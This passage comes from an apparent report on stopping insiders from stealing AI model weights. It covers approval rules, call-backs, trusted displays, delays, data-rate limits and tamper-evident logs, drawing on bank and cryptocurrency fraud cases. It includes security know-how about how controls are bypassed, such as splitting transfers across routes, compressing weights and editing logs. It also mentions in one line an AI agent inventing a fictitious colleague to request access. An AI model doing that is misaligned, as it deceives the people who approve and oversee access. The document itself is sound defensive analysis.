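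### Refusals that other people can see

In the calculation at the start, a refusal helped only if somebody reported it. A laboratory can build reporting into the system instead of relying on the approver to do it. The system can close the request at the first refusal and send any appeal to a named reviewer outside the team, who sees the original reason, the objection and any change in the engineer's story. This brings *r* close to one and the engineer's chance of success back towards 20%.

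The burden falls on honest engineers whose approvers refuse by mistake. If approvers wrongly refuse two honest requests in every 100, a laboratory with 1,000 requests a year will have about 20 appeals to hear, which one reviewer can manage. A more serious problem is that approvers may hesitate to refuse if they know that every refusal starts a formal process against a colleague. If this hesitation makes them accept 30% of false reasons instead of 20%, a dishonest engineer will succeed 30% of the time, still far less than the 69% for one who can keep asking. The laboratory can limit this hesitation by treating appeals as routine.

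When a request needs two approvers, the screen should hide each one's approval from the other until both have decided, because seeing a colleague's approval gives an approver an excuse to check less.

### Keeping conflicting roles apart

A requester who can change the list of approvers doesn't need to find a lenient one. David Clark and David Wilson set out rules against this kind of abuse in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security was mainly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. Businesses had long done this by separating duties. In their example of a purchase, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorises payment. Someone who controlled all four steps could pay a fictitious supplier for goods that never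 arrived.

Under Clark and Wilson's model, people can change important data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which person may run which program on which data. Somebody must certify that the list keeps conflicting duties apart. Anyone who can certify a program or change its entry on the list may not run that program. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that employees who collude can defeat this separation, and suggested choosing people at random for some operations so that a conspiracy could succeed only by luck.

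At an AI laboratory, the equivalent rules would prevent anyone who can edit the list of approvers from requesting or approving access to the weights. They would also prevent the author of a migration plan from approving a copy made under it. The system has to apply these rules to people rather than accounts, or an engineer with two accounts could fill two roles. An engineer may still request access on Monday and approve someone else's request on Tuesday, because requesting and approving conflict only within a single request.

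These rules are among the easiest to enforce, because software can check them without judging anyone's intentions, but they don't address the risk from two friends in properly separated roles.

### When only five people understand the system

Most of these measures work best with a large pool of approvers, but the teams that look after model weights may be small. In a team where five engineers understand the storage system well enough to judge a request, one may be the requester, another on leave and a third asleep in a different time zone. A fourth may have a conflicting role because they wrote the migration plan. The requester can then easily identify the one remaining approver in advance, and the work stops if that person is busy.

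Bunn saw the same difficulty at nuclear sites, where a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. Norman warns that when a rule holds up work, the most dedicated employees are the ones who find a way round it, because they know they have a deadline to meet but an attack may never happen.

The laboratory could teach people outside the team to judge these requests, but this would take experts' time and give more people detailed knowledge of how the weights are stored. Any of them might misuse that knowledge or, like the man at Brink's-Mat, pass it on. The laboratory could instead ask engineers to book planned transfers a few days ahead, so that the system can choose approvers from everyone qualified, not only those awake at the time. This is easy for a migration scheduled weeks ahead. For urgent repairs, the laboratory would have to keep at least two qualified people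 on call besides whoever is doing the work, which in a team of five would put each engineer on call for much of the year.

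## Checking a request through a second channel

A randomly chosen approver, perhaps from another team, may never have spoken to the engineer who wants the weights. Somebody else could be using the engineer's account, and the text of the request would look the same. Banks have long dealt with this problem by using call-backs, the most familiar kind of second-channel verification. An employee who receives a payment instruction telephones the person who supposedly sent it and pays only if that person confirms it.

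### The call-back, step by step

When the request to copy a model arrives, the approver leaves it open without replying. The approver then looks up the engineer in the laboratory's staff directory and rings the number listed there, ignoring any number, link or meeting invitation in the request. When the engineer answers, the approver asks what they have requested and lets them name the model, the destination and the amount of data before comparing the answers with the screen. If the approver read the details out, the person on the phone could simply say yes. The approver then records whom they called, on which number and what that person confirmed.

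Most of the protection comes from looking up the requester's contact details in the directory, because anyone who can send a false request can also include a false telephone number for an accomplice to answer. Looking the person up also exposes a requester who doesn't exist, such as a colleague made up by an AI agent. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator gives the public similar advice in *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. Anyone who gets a call from someone claiming to be their bank and asking for money should hang up and ring the bank on its public number, or on 159, a short number the industry set up for this purpose.

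An approver might hope to learn three things from the call:

- Is this really the colleague?
- Is this exactly what the colleague asked for?
- Is the stated need real?

The engineer is the right person to confirm who made a request and which files it covers, because an impostor will not answer the engineer's own phone line and the engineer knows which files they requested. The engineer's word is very weak evidence that the request is necessary, because someone who has invented a migration in writing will also confirm it by phone, probably with more detail.

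A call-back makes deception slightly harder for a dishonest colleague. They have to lie aloud to someone who can ask follow-up questions, and they can't later claim that a thief was using their account. This may deter a nervous insider, but it gives the approver no new facts about the migration.

### A familiar face at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, inviting him to a group video call about confidential transactions. Police said everyone else on the call was fake (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). The employee had been suspicious at first but put his doubts aside (Fortune, 2024). He then made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million).

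*LCQ9*, the Hong Kong Government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024, gives the official account without naming the firm. The police believed that the fraudsters had made the video conference in advance from public video and audio of the officer, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. The fraudster gave the instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining details by instant message.

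The employee got an email, then saw the finance chief's face, then received messages, but the fraudster had chosen all of these channels, so none of them could independently confirm the request. Dezeen reports that the fraud came to light when the employee raised the matter with headquarters. By then the money had gone. Asking headquarters before the first transfer would have taken a few minutes.

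Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, said the fraudsters had not compromised any of the firm's systems. In the World Economic Forum interview *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), he said that after the fraud he tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. It took him about 45 minutes, and the result was not very convincing.

Hong Kong's police have advised people to ask a caller to turn their head and to watch for oddities in the picture. This would probably have exposed a recorded fake, but it is a poor long-term defence. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts people's success at identifying deepfakes at 55–60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The police also recommended verifying by telephone, which should remain useful for longer. If the approver dials a number from the directory,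 the quality of the fake hardly matters, because the impostor also has to control the real person's telephone.

Criminals sometimes take over the phone number used to check a request. In a SIM swap, they get a phone company to move the victim's number to their own phone. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 971 SIM-swap complaints in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. Laboratory staff can avoid most of this risk by calling the engineer through an internal system that requires the engineer's own security key, or by walking over to the engineer's desk.

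Most impersonation of colleagues and suppliers is cruder than what happened at Arup. The FBI classes it as business email compromise, in which a criminal imitates or takes over a trusted person's email account to get a payment. American authorities received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Nacha (2025), which runs the main US network for bank transfers, reported 21,442 complaints and nearly $2.8 billion in losses for 2024. Only 135 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, accounting for $30.3 million, or 1% of the losses.

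That 1% is probably too low, since the recipient of a well-written email can't tell whether AI wrote it. Across all kinds of fraud, losses in complaints that mentioned AI came to $893 million, most of it from investment scams, and the FBI thinks many victims of those scams don't realise how much AI was involved. Even so, a business that worries only about deepfakes is preparing for a small part of the problem, because an ordinary email is often enough if nobody rings the supposed sender.

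### What payee checks achieved in Britain

Call-backs are hard to evaluate because businesses rarely publish how many they make or what they find. British banks have better data on a related check called Confirmation of Payee. When a customer sets up a new payment, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account, and warns the customer if the names differ. Like a call to a number from the directory, this gives the payer information that didn't come from the fraudster.

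The regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the check in 2019, and later estimated its effect on the scams it could plausibly prevent, such as false invoices and impersonation. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) compares the third quarter of 2020 with later periods:

| Compared with | Change in value | Change in number |
|---|---|---|
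| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

The number of scams fell more than their value, so the check seems to have stopped mainly smaller ones. It is less clear why the effect disappeared. The regulator saw some evidence that fraudsters had moved to banks and payment firms without the check. Those providers handled less than 5% of transactions on Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system, but received 15–20% of these scams by value. Several firms said criminals had also learned to persuade customers to ignore the warning. Other fraud controls changed over the same period, and the regulator admitted it was hard to separate their effects.

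It decided to extend the check to about 400 more firms. It estimated the cost at around £20 million a year and the measurable savings at £6.5 million to £19 million. It thought the true savings would be much higher, because closing the gaps would leave fraudsters fewer places to go. The check now covers more than 99% of Faster Payments.

Recent losses are consistent with that reasoning. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* found that in 2025 losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive or another senior officer fell by 53% to £5.6 million, and losses to false invoices and changed bank details fell to £41.3 million, the lowest on record. These falls can't all be credited to payee checks, because since October 2024 banks have also had to reimburse most victims, which gives them a strong reason to stop scams themselves. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud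 and improve consumer protection* found that scam losses over Faster Payments fell by about 21% after that rule took effect.

Over the same year, losses to scams in which the payee was who the customer thought rose by 35% to £437 million. The customer might pay a seller who never delivers, or invest in a fund that doesn't exist. The name on the account matches, and UK Finance observes that people who trust the payee are likely to go ahead whatever the warning says. Part of the rise reflects older scams that victims only recently recognised, and the figures can't show whether the same criminals switched methods. But they show how much people can lose after a correct identity check. Like the fraudulent seller, a dishonest engineer uses a genuine name and lies about what will happen next.

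### Three signatures at Bybit

In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only if several employees signed, at least three according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The signers reviewed what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet that held the money.

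The right people signed, using their own devices, but they relied on an outside supplier's web page to show them the transaction. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the theft to one of the supplier's developers, who had fallen for a social engineering attack. The thieves used that developer's access to change what the page displayed. A fourth or fifth signature would probably have made no difference, because everybody relied on the same page. Sagan feared the same kind of common-mode error among guards, though with an insider as the cause instead of a web page.

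An ordinary call-back would not have caught the altered transaction at Bybit either. If one of the signers had rung the colleague who proposed the transfer, the colleague would have described the same routine transfer that the signer saw on the screen. A call-back compares the request with what the approver's screen displays, but at Bybit the screen displayed something different from what the employees were signing.

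The remedy is a trusted display, a separate device that independently determines what the approver is about to sign. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking each transaction on a separate, secure computer. That computer calculates a hash, a short code that comes out completely different if any detail of the transaction changes. The device that holds the signing key displays its own hash of the transaction it received. The signer compares the two codes and stops if they differ.

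This works only if neither code comes from the web page. The approver, who may be tired, also has to compare two long strings of meaningless characters, and many people will glance at the first few and sign. A display that shows the destination and the effect in plain words is easier to use, provided the approver can trust whatever translates the code into words.

An AI laboratory could apply the same idea to the approval screen. A second program, maintained by a different team, would read the permission that the access system is about to grant and show it on the approver's own device, including the model, the destination, the amount of data (one terabyte, for example) and the duration (four hours). The approver's security key would sign those details, and the access system would grant nothing else. An attacker would then have to alter two separately run systems in the same way. Most requests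 are not risky enough to justify this, but a complete copy of the weights may be worth as much to a thief as Bybit's wallet.

### Asking the owner of the need

To find out whether the need is real, the approver has to ask someone other than the requester. For the engineer's migration, that is the project's manager or someone else who planned the work. The approver takes the manager's name from the laboratory's list of projects, because an engineer who lies about the work can also name a friend as its manager.

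The approver should ask the manager an open question. "Which copies of the model does your project need this week, who is making them, and where are they going?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Is this migration yours?" If the manager doesn't mention the engineer's copy, the approver has learned something that talking to the engineer would not have revealed. The manager should answer before hearing the details of the request, as with the nurses' independent checks.

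No experiment has tested this version in an AI laboratory. The best evidence for it is a single case, in which a telephone call to an outside firm exposed Jérôme Kerviel's fictitious trades at Société Générale.

The benefit can be roughly estimated from the earlier illustration, in which an assigned approver accepts a false reason 20% of the time. An ordinary call-back leaves that at 20%, because the engineer confirms the story every time. Suppose the project manager carelessly vouches for a false need 30% of the time. If the approver and the manager judge separately and both must agree, the engineer succeeds 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). If the approver relies on the manager's yes alone, the engineer succeeds 30% of the time, which is worse than not asking the manager. So the manager should confirm the need, and the approver should still judge the rest of the request.

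| What has gone wrong | Calling the requester back | Trusted display | Asking the owner of the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor is using a colleague's account | Likely to catch it | No help | Catches it if the impostor invented the need |
| Somebody has altered what the approver will sign | Helps only if the change is visible on the screen | Likely to catch it | No help |
| A real colleague has invented the need | No help | No help | Likely to catch it |
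| A real colleague will misuse access that the work does require | No help | No help | No help |

Asking the owner can fail even without collusion. A busy manager may know only what the engineer said in last week's meeting, so the approver hears the engineer's account secondhand, as happened when Kerviel's trading assistant passed on his explanation. It helps to ask how the manager knows, and whether the work was in the plan before the request arrived. If the engineer is also the project manager, the approver needs to ask someone on the receiving end, such as the team that runs the new machines, which should be expecting a terabyte of data.

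### Delay, fatigue and replies in the same chat

The most common mistake in a second-channel check is making it in the same channel as the request. A request arrives in a chat, the approver replies "Is this really you?", and the answer is yes. If someone else has taken over the account, they have just confirmed their own request. Starting a new conversation in the same program has the same flaw, as does ringing the number at the bottom of an emailed request. People do this because it takes seconds and feels like checking. A form that requires the approver to enter the number they dialled, and compares it with the directory, makes the mistake harder to make by accident.

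The directory also needs protection. If engineers can edit their own entries, an intruder who gets into an engineer's account can change the phone number listed there before sending the request. The form should therefore warn the approver about any recent change, so that the approver can reach the engineer through their manager instead.

Secrecy is another obstacle. The Arup employee believed that he was dealing with confidential transactions, so he had good reason not to mention them to colleagues. Some real projects at an AI laboratory are secret too. The laboratory can name a few people who are cleared to know about every such project, so that an approver always has someone to ask. It can also make clear that no executive can waive the call, which makes it much less awkward to ring the head of research, who will then expect it.

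The calls also take time. If each request takes the approver ten minutes and the engineer and project manager five minutes each, 1,000 requests a year take about 333 hours, or roughly eight working weeks, not counting the time engineers spend waiting for an answer. Approvers will also stop listening carefully after 1,000 calls in which every answer is honest. British banks limit the burden by checking the name when a customer sets up a new payment, not every time the customer pays the same person. If a laboratory required calls only for copies to a new destination, and there were 50 of those a year, the work would fall to about 17 hours.

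A dishonest engineer could respond by using a destination that the laboratory already knows, just as fraudsters moved to the banks that didn't check names. Calling to confirm new destinations makes sense only if the engineer can't easily move the files elsewhere from the existing ones.

Some calls will go unanswered, so the rule must cover that case. If the approver may go ahead after two failed attempts, a dishonest requester can wait to submit the request until the project manager is on a long flight. The approver should hold the request until the manager or a named deputy answers, even if an honest engineer loses an evening's work.

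## Time delays and limits on how much can move

When a request waits overnight for a project manager, other people also have time to notice something wrong with it. A laboratory can create that time deliberately by waiting three days before starting any approved copy of the weights, or by limiting how fast the files can leave. Either measure can still work after an insider has deceived the approver.

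### What can happen during the wait

If the rule fixes the length of the wait, the engineer gains nothing by saying that the launch is tonight, because the approver can't grant access tonight for any reason. The wait also gives the approver time to consult other people. An approver who felt uneasy on Monday can ask the project manager on Tuesday and withdraw the approval before anything has moved.

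People who had no part in the approval can also object if the system tells them about the planned copy. The most useful people to tell are those who have information that didn't come from the requester, such as the project's manager and the team that runs the destination machines. The system should also notify the owner of the requesting account through a channel that an intruder in the account can't block. Each notice should name the model, the destination and the time when copying will start, and each recipient should be able to cancel the copy. Cancelling should be easier than restarting, because a delay of a few days after a mistaken cancellation is much less harmful than the theft of the weights.

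If the system notifies nobody, or notifies only people who can't cancel the request, the delay doesn't help, because a dishonest engineer can submit the request earlier. The delay may do harm if the approver checks less carefully because they expect somebody to catch a bad request later. Sagan feared the same kind of shirking among guards.

### How long the wait should be

A simple model shows how the length of the delay matters. Suppose that somebody takes *m* hours on average to notice a bad request, and that the chance of noticing it in the next hour stays the same however long it has been waiting. The chance that nobody has noticed after *T* hours is then e^(−*T*/*m*), where e is about 2.718. The chance that somebody has noticed is:

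1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)

If *m* is 24 hours, a 72-hour delay gives a chance of 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. A one-day delay gives 63%, and a four-hour delay only 15%. Extra days soon add little, as a fourth day raises the chance only from 95% to 98%.

Only the ratio of the delay (*T*) to the average time to notice (*m*) matters, so tripling the delay has the same effect as making people notice three times as fast. A longer delay also slows honest engineers, so faster noticing is the better place to start. Notifying more people helps if they look independently. If five people would each take 120 hours on average to notice, the first of them will notice after an average of 24 hours. That average could be much longer if each assumes the others are looking.

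The 24-hour figure is an assumption. A laboratory could measure its own by submitting harmless test requests that somebody ought to cancel and timing how long the cancellation takes. If that figure were a week, a 72-hour delay would catch only 35% of bad requests.

The model is also too optimistic in some ways. It assumes that somebody would eventually notice every theft, but if one theft in five looks completely ordinary, staff will catch at most 80%, however long the delay. People also notice less at weekends, so a laboratory should count the delay in working days. Noticing a problem is also not enough to stop it. Control staff at Société Générale noticed anomalies in Jérôme Kerviel's trades 74 times before anyone stopped him. *m* should therefore be the average time until somebody cancels the request, which may be much longer than the time until somebody first questions it.

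### Slowing the data down

A delay gives people time before the copying starts, when they have only a request to look at. A limit on the rate of outgoing data makes the copying itself take longer, so people can notice the traffic even if nobody requested or approved it. The same formula applies, with *T* as the time the copy takes. For the one-terabyte model in the earlier example, the results are:

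| Speed limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Chance somebody notices in time if *m* is 24 hours | If *m* is one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 11% | 2% |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 69% | 15% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | Over 99.9% | 81% |

Somebody who interrupts the copy halfway also leaves the thief with half a model, which is probably of little use without the rest.

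These figures assume that someone is watching the outgoing traffic, that the thief can't make the files smaller and that all the data leaves by one route. If a thief stored each of the model's 500 billion numbers in half a byte instead of two, with some loss of quality, the copy would shrink to a quarter of a terabyte. Sending it at one megabyte a second would take just under three days, and the chance of someone noticing would be about 94%. If the thief instead sent the full terabyte by ten routes, each limited to one megabyte a second, it would take 28 hours. A thief who did both would need only seven hours, and the chance of someone noticing would fall to 25%. The limit therefore has to cover the total leaving by every route, and the alarm has to sound well before a terabyte has gone, though neither measure helps if somebody can carry a disk out of the machine room.

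A tight limit is practical where only text needs to leave, because a million English words take up only about six megabytes. Anthropic already limits outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights. A legitimate migration is harder to accommodate, since few projects can wait 11.6 days for one copy. The laboratory could allow fast transfers between its own approved sites and keep the slow limit for everywhere else. The right to add a site to the approved list would then be nearly as sensitive as the right to copy the weights, and would need its own approval and delay.

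### Time locks and held payments

Banks have long used timed locks to protect vaults from people who know the combination. A time lock keeps the vault shut until a set hour, even if someone enters the correct combination. A time-delay lock accepts the combination but opens only after a wait, which is a problem for a robber who wants to leave quickly. In *Safe Locks*, Peyronnet (1975) criticised the lack of time-delay locks in European banks and recommended a law like the US Bank Protection Act of 1968, which, according to the article's abstract, required them on all bank vaults. *Regulation P*, a US rule on bank security, also required an alarm or similar device to notify the police promptly of a robbery or burglary. Such an alarm makes the delay much more useful, because the police can be on their way while the robber waits.

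Delays are harder to impose on payments, which customers expect to arrive quickly. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* explains that British payment firms normally had to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have let them hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. By the end of the first business day after the order, the firm must establish reasonable grounds to suspect dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It may hold the payment only for as long as its enquiries require. It must tell the payer about the hold, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, and cover any interest or charges that the delay causes.

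The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how firms should use that time. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions but does not by itself justify a hold. Some firms wanted confirmation that they could also use the wait to talk a payer out of sending the money. They pointed out that a payer who trusts a fraudster may respond to a refusal by sending the money through another firm. The FCA confirmed that the rules don't prevent firms from trying to dissuade payers.

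Nobody appears to have measured how well the holds work. In *Payments*, a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Blake (2026) said the Treasury did not collect data on their use or effectiveness. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) excluded the delay law. Losses to scams in which victims authorise the payment themselves rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). That rise doesn't show that the holds failed, because losses might have risen further without them.

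A laboratory would need a broader rule than the British one, which lets a firm hold a payment only after it becomes suspicious. A dishonest engineer's request may give nobody a reason for suspicion, so it makes more sense to delay every request of a certain kind, such as all copies to a new destination. Under the FCA's guidance, a firm whose enquiries lead it to suspect the payer rather than someone else no longer has to share its concerns with the payer. A laboratory should similarly be able to extend a wait without telling the engineer what prompted it.

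### The missing delay at Drift

Some jointly controlled cryptocurrency funds use software to enforce a delay, called a timelock. Once enough people have signed a transaction, everybody can see it, but it takes effect only after a set period. Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading platform, had no such delay when thieves took about $285 million from it on 1 April 2026.

Drift's statement, quoted in Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026), describes a "rapid takeover" of its Security Council's administrative powers. The fullest early reconstruction is *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), which the security firm BlockSec published two days after the theft. Any two of the council's five members could authorise an administrative change with immediate effect. BlockSec concluded that the thieves had misled two members into signing malicious transactions in advance.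 It worked from public transaction records and Drift's timeline, before Drift had published a full account, so the times and amounts are more certain than the explanation of how the thieves got the signatures.

Signed transactions on Drift's network normally expire quickly. The thieves used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signature valid until somebody cancels it. Honest users need this when they sign on an offline device, but it also let the thieves collect signatures and wait. By 23 March they apparently had two signatures. On 27 March Drift changed the council's membership, which made the old signatures useless, but by 30 March the thieves seem to have obtained replacements. BlockSec suggests that the change may even have helped them, because members expect to sign administrative requests during a handover.

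The thieves controlled the platform almost as soon as they submitted the signed transactions. They created a market for a nearly worthless token of their own, inflated its price and relaxed the withdrawal limits. They then borrowed real assets against the token in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. If noticing takes 24 hours on average, the chance of noticing within 12 minutes is less than 1%. A two-day timelock on the change of control would have raised that chance to 86%, if somebody had been watching and could cancel the change. *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also blames instant execution for leaving Drift without an "emergency brake".

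It is less certain that anybody would have been watching. Traces of the first two signatures were on the public record for nine days before the theft, and nobody seems to have acted on them. But those traces were obscure, and a pending transfer of control over the whole platform would have been far easier to recognise.

The theft also shows that a delay has to start when the complete, approved action becomes visible to the people who can cancel it. If Drift had counted a two-day delay from the moment its members signed, the delay could have run out while the thieves were still waiting. Unused approvals should expire, so that an engineer can't collect one during a busy week and use it months later.

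Drift had limits on withdrawals, but the thieves relaxed them as soon as they took control. At a laboratory, any change that raises a data limit or shortens a delay should itself wait for as long as the existing rule requires.

### Two keyholders in Belfast

A gang coerced both keyholders in the £26.5 million Northern Bank robbery of December 2004. The timing of the robbery helps show which delays would have made a difference.

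Most of the published detail comes from the prosecution's opening speech in a later trial, reported in The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*. The gang seized the two men, Chris Ward and his supervisor Kevin McMullan, on the evening of Sunday 19 December and told them to go to work as usual the next day. The Irish Examiner's *Northern Bank staff sent home ahead of robbery, court hears* reports McMullan's later testimony that he sent staff home early so that he and Ward could empty the vault.

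The gang then tested whether anybody had noticed. At 6.19 on Monday evening Ward left the bank with a bag of cash, handed it over at a bus stop and returned nine minutes later. The bag held more than $2 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*. Once satisfied that nobody had alerted the police, the gang sent a van, which collected one load and came back for another. The men guarding Ward's family ordered that nobody call the police until 11 that night, and left at 10.15.

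A 15-minute time-delay lock would have achieved very little, because the gang had controlled both keyholders for most of a day and could have waited. A time lock that kept the vault shut from the end of the working day would have been more useful, since it would have forced the gang to move the money while other employees were in the building. But McMullan was able to send those employees home, so the vault would have had to lock when they left, with neither keyholder able to override it.

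If Northern Bank had required several days' notice to another office before anyone removed a large amount of cash, the gang would have had to hold two households and explain their absence for all that time. It had already planned for one day's absence by arranging for Ward's relatives to contact people who might miss them on the Monday. A longer wait might also have put the hostages in more danger, so the delay would have done most good if the gang had known about it beforehand and given up the plan. RANE's *Ireland the latest tiger kidnapping trend* (2006) similarly argues that two-person approval forces kidnappers either to run two operations at once or to choose another target, but the Northern Bank gang had already run two at once.

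A limit on the amount might have been the simplest protection. If the vault had released no more than £1 million after closing time without permission from another office, the gang would have left with roughly what was in the bag. SecurityInfoWatch reports that the vault was unusually full that Monday because of the Christmas trade, so the lack of a limit was especially expensive.

Prosecutors later accused Ward of being the gang's inside man, partly because he had changed the rota that put him on duty with McMullan. Ward denied it. The Independent's *Man cleared of £26.5m bank robbery* (2008) reports that the prosecution dropped the charges in October 2008 and the court cleared him. During the trial his barrister said that the rota had hung on the inside of a door, where 35 to 40 staff as well as cleaners, guards and delivery workers could see it. He also said that a panic alarm had never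 been connected, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*. If both claims are right, many people could have told the gang whom to target, and at least one way of raising the alarm did not work.

Even when colleagues notice a theft, they may not stop it. In February 2009 robbers took hostages and forced a Bank of Ireland employee in Dublin to bring them €7.6 million. Colleagues who had seen a photograph of the hostages helped him collect the cash. More than two hours seem to have passed before the bank told the police, although its protocol required it to do so immediately, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ahern ‘concerned’ over delay in notifying gardaí about tiger raid*. The colleagues' reaction is understandable, but it is a reason to send the alarm to people outside the building, who can decide what to do without facing the frightened employee.

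### When waiting would do harm

Emergency access exists for work that can't wait 72 hours. If a deployed model starts showing customers one another's private messages at three in the morning, the engineer on duty has to act before a second approver wakes up.

Emergency access can also be a dishonest insider's easiest route, because it removes the approver, the call-back and the delay, and nobody has time to check whether the emergency is real. An engineer who maintains the system may be able to cause a fault, or can wait for a genuine one. If honest colleagues use emergency access every week because ordinary approval takes a day, nobody will notice one more use, just as Hofling's nurses had stopped seeing a telephone order as a breach of the rules. Fast ordinary approval is therefore one of the best ways to keep emergency access rare.

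The usual answer is to sound an alarm immediately and require a review afterwards. The alarm reduces *m*, the average time to notice. If *m* falls from 24 hours to 15 minutes, somebody will almost certainly notice a 2.8-hour copy before it finishes. That is about as much protection as slowing the copy to one megabyte a second, but it doesn't slow honest work. The protection depends on the alarm reaching somebody who is awake, doesn't report to the engineer and has the power to cut off access.

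The reviewer should find out what the emergency was, whether ordinary approval could have dealt with it and whether the engineer did anything the emergency didn't require. A reviewer can read every command if emergency access is used five times a year, but at five times a day the reviews will soon become a formality. The system can suspend an engineer's emergency rights until somebody completes the review, which gives the whole team a reason to get it done.

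A later review deters people who plan to keep their jobs, but does little to deter someone who has already decided to leave with the weights. For irreversible actions, the laboratory therefore has to restrict what emergency access permits. Most emergencies call for stopping a model, restoring an earlier version or blocking a user, none of which requires copying the weights elsewhere. Emergency access could let staff take these steps without the usual wait while keeping the limit on outgoing data. If someone responds to the alarm after an hour, a limit of one megabyte a second keeps the loss to at most 3.6 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the model. At 100 megabytes a second, the loss could be more than a third of the model.

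A fire or flood at a data centre could still create a real need to move the weights quickly. The laboratory can prepare by having engineers store a protected copy at a second site under the ordinary rules.

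## Logs, reconciliation and audits

A reviewer looking into an emergency the next morning relies mostly on the audit log to work out what the engineer did. If the engineer talked a colleague into approving a theft, the approval will look normal, because a real approver consented under their own name. The reviewer can see that something went wrong only if the log also covers what happened before and after the approval.

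### What the log has to contain

The log should at least identify the requester and the approver and keep the stated reason in the requester's own words. It should also record what the engineer then did with the access and any requests that approvers refused.

The reason given for a request is easier to check later. An approver who reads that a migration is due on Thursday can only judge whether that sounds likely, but a reviewer a month later can find out whether the migration took place.

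The log should record refusals, because a request that one approver passed after two others had turned it down deserves a closer look than one that passed at the first attempt. It should also keep withdrawn requests, because an engineer may withdraw a request as soon as an approver starts asking questions. Saving what the approver's screen displayed helps a reviewer tell whether the approver believed false information or ignored a warning.

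One of the security controls in NIST's catalogue requires "irrefutable evidence" that a particular person took an action, such as approving something. Digital signatures can provide this evidence, but they prove only that somebody used the approver's key, not who used it. Another NIST control helps establish who did by comparing computer logs with records of who was in the building. If an approval came from a desk in the office an hour after the approver badged out, somebody else was probably using their credential.

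### Keeping requesters and approvers out of the log

Neither the engineer nor the approver should be able to change log entries. An engineer who can edit the log can make a stolen terabyte look like a small file. An approver who realises that a colleague has fooled them may also be tempted to edit it, to make their checks look more thorough.

Administrators are harder to keep away from the logs because they run the machines that hold them. NIST warns that people with privileged access may stop the logging or modify the records when they are being audited themselves. In its catalogue, it suggests letting only a few of them manage the logs and giving others read-only access. An organisation can also keep the records on a physically separate system, or on media that nobody can overwrite.

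NIST's control on dual authorization for audit information covers moving and deleting it, but doesn't explicitly cover altering it, such as when an insider changes "1,000 gigabytes" to "40 gigabytes" in a log entry. The explanation of a US defence requirement in STIG Viewer's *The operating system must enforce dual authorization for movement and/or deletion* (2024) is broader, calling for two people to approve any manual manipulation. Even then, an insider who can persuade a colleague to approve a copy may be able to persuade one to approve a change to the log.

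Chained hashes, which use the same short codes that signers can compare to detect an altered transaction, make such changes visible even if two people agreed to them. Each time the system adds an entry, it calculates a hash of that entry together with the previous entry's hash. If *e*ₙ is entry number *n* and *h*ₙ is its hash, then:

*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose the log has 500 entries and somebody alters entry 200. Its stored hash no longer matches its contents. If they recalculate that hash, entry 201 no longer matches, because its hash was calculated using the old one. To hide the change, they have to recalculate all 301 hashes from entry 200 to the end.

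An insider who alters an entry can use a computer to recalculate the later hashes in less than a second, so the chain gives little protection if the only copy of the hashes sits beside the log. The laboratory has to send the latest hash regularly to people the insider can't influence, such as another team or an outside auditor. If they saved the hash of entry 500 last night and the insider then changes that entry or an earlier one, the recalculated hash won't match the saved one. NIST recommends a related method, in which the system signs hashes with a secret key and anyone with the matching public key can check them.

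A hash chain can't recover the original contents of an altered entry, so the laboratory also needs a second copy of the log. An insider can still rewrite recent entries before the system sends out the next hash, which gives them up to an hour if it sends one hourly. Hashes also can't detect an entry that was false when the system first wrote it.

### Comparing approvals with what happened

The best way to find false or missing entries is reconciliation, which means comparing records that different people keep. For an AI laboratory, the most useful comparison is between the copies that approvers allowed and the data that actually moved.

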